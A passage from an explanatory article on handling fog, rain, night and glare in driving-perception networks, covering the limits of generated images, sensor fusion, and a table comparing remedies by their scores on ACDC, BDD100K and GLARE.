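It does not apply to weather programs and simulators, whose rules come from physics and programmers rather than training images. It also fails where outsiders can't search the training set, as with a company's private recordings. Geng and colleagues suggest using generators for combinations that are absent from the training set. They also cite a medical study in which generated images beat retrieved ones, but that generator was first trained on real medical images, so comparing against those images would have been fairer.

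### Adding another sensor

None of these remedies can recover a pedestrian the camera didn't capture. Sensor fusion gives a network readings from several sensors at once, so radar can reveal a car in fog and lidar can reveal a person on an unlit road. The network learns how much weight to give each sensor, and in dense fog it might give more weight to radar for distance and use the camera only for nearby objects.

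Fusion also has limits. Radar can't tell what color a traffic light is, and no sensor on the vehicle can detect painted lines through packed snow. The network also needs training recordings from all the sensors in the same bad weather, which are scarcer than images alone. Synthetic data could help, but the fog in the image has to match the fog in the lidar scan. Clear2Fog can produce both, although Mohamed and Huang tested only the images.

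### The remedies side by side

The rows below are comparable only where the network and the test are the same. Validation and test scores on ACDC differ by several points even for similar models, and the two detection tests use different IoU thresholds. Any ACDC score from a method that used ACDC training images may partly reflect adaptation to that dataset's camera and streets. Scores are in percent.

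| Remedy | Network | Real bad-weather images needed | Score before and after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog | RefineNet | None | 46.4 → 45.6 mIoU | ACDC test, fog |
| Synthetic fog and adaptation | RefineNet | Unlabelled fog | 46.4 → 51.2 mIoU | ACDC test, fog |
| Real labels | RefineNet | 400 labelled, fog | 46.4 → 63.6 mIoU | ACDC test, fog |
| Adaptation (FDA) | DeepLabv2 | 1,600 unlabelled | 38.0 → 45.7 mIoU | ACDC test |
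| Real labels | DeepLabv2 | 100 labelled | 38.0 → 47.1 mIoU | ACDC test |
| Real labels | DeepLabv2 | 1,600 labelled | 38.0 → 55.3 mIoU | ACDC test |
| Real labels | HRNet | 1,600 labelled | 35.3 → 75.0 mIoU | ACDC test |
| Labels from another condition | DeepLabv3+ | 400 labelled, fog | 25.0 → 40.7 mIoU | ACDC test, night |
| Adaptation with pixel mixing | DINOv3 backbone | 1,600 unlabelled | 75.7 mIoU, of which mixing added 1.3 to 2.0 | ACDC test |
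| Pretrained backbone | Rein | None beyond pretraining | 77.6 mIoU, no baseline | ACDC test |
| Pretrained backbone and adaptation | Rein, giant DINOv2 | 1,600 unlabelled | 78.4 mIoU, no exact baseline | ACDC test |
| Synthetic mix | Rein | 20 unlabelled per condition | 74.3 → 75.2 mIoU | ACDC validation, average of four conditions |
| Real labels | Rein | 1,600 labelled | 74.3 → 78.1 mIoU | ACDC validation, average of four conditions |
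| Synthetic rain | Faster R-CNN | None | 31.6 → 22.1 mAP | BDD100K, rain |
| Adaptation | Faster R-CNN | Unlabelled rain | 31.6 → 34.5 mAP | BDD100K, rain |
| Real labels | Several detectors | Part of 2,157 labelled, glare | 19.4 → 39.6 mAP | GLARE, traffic signs |
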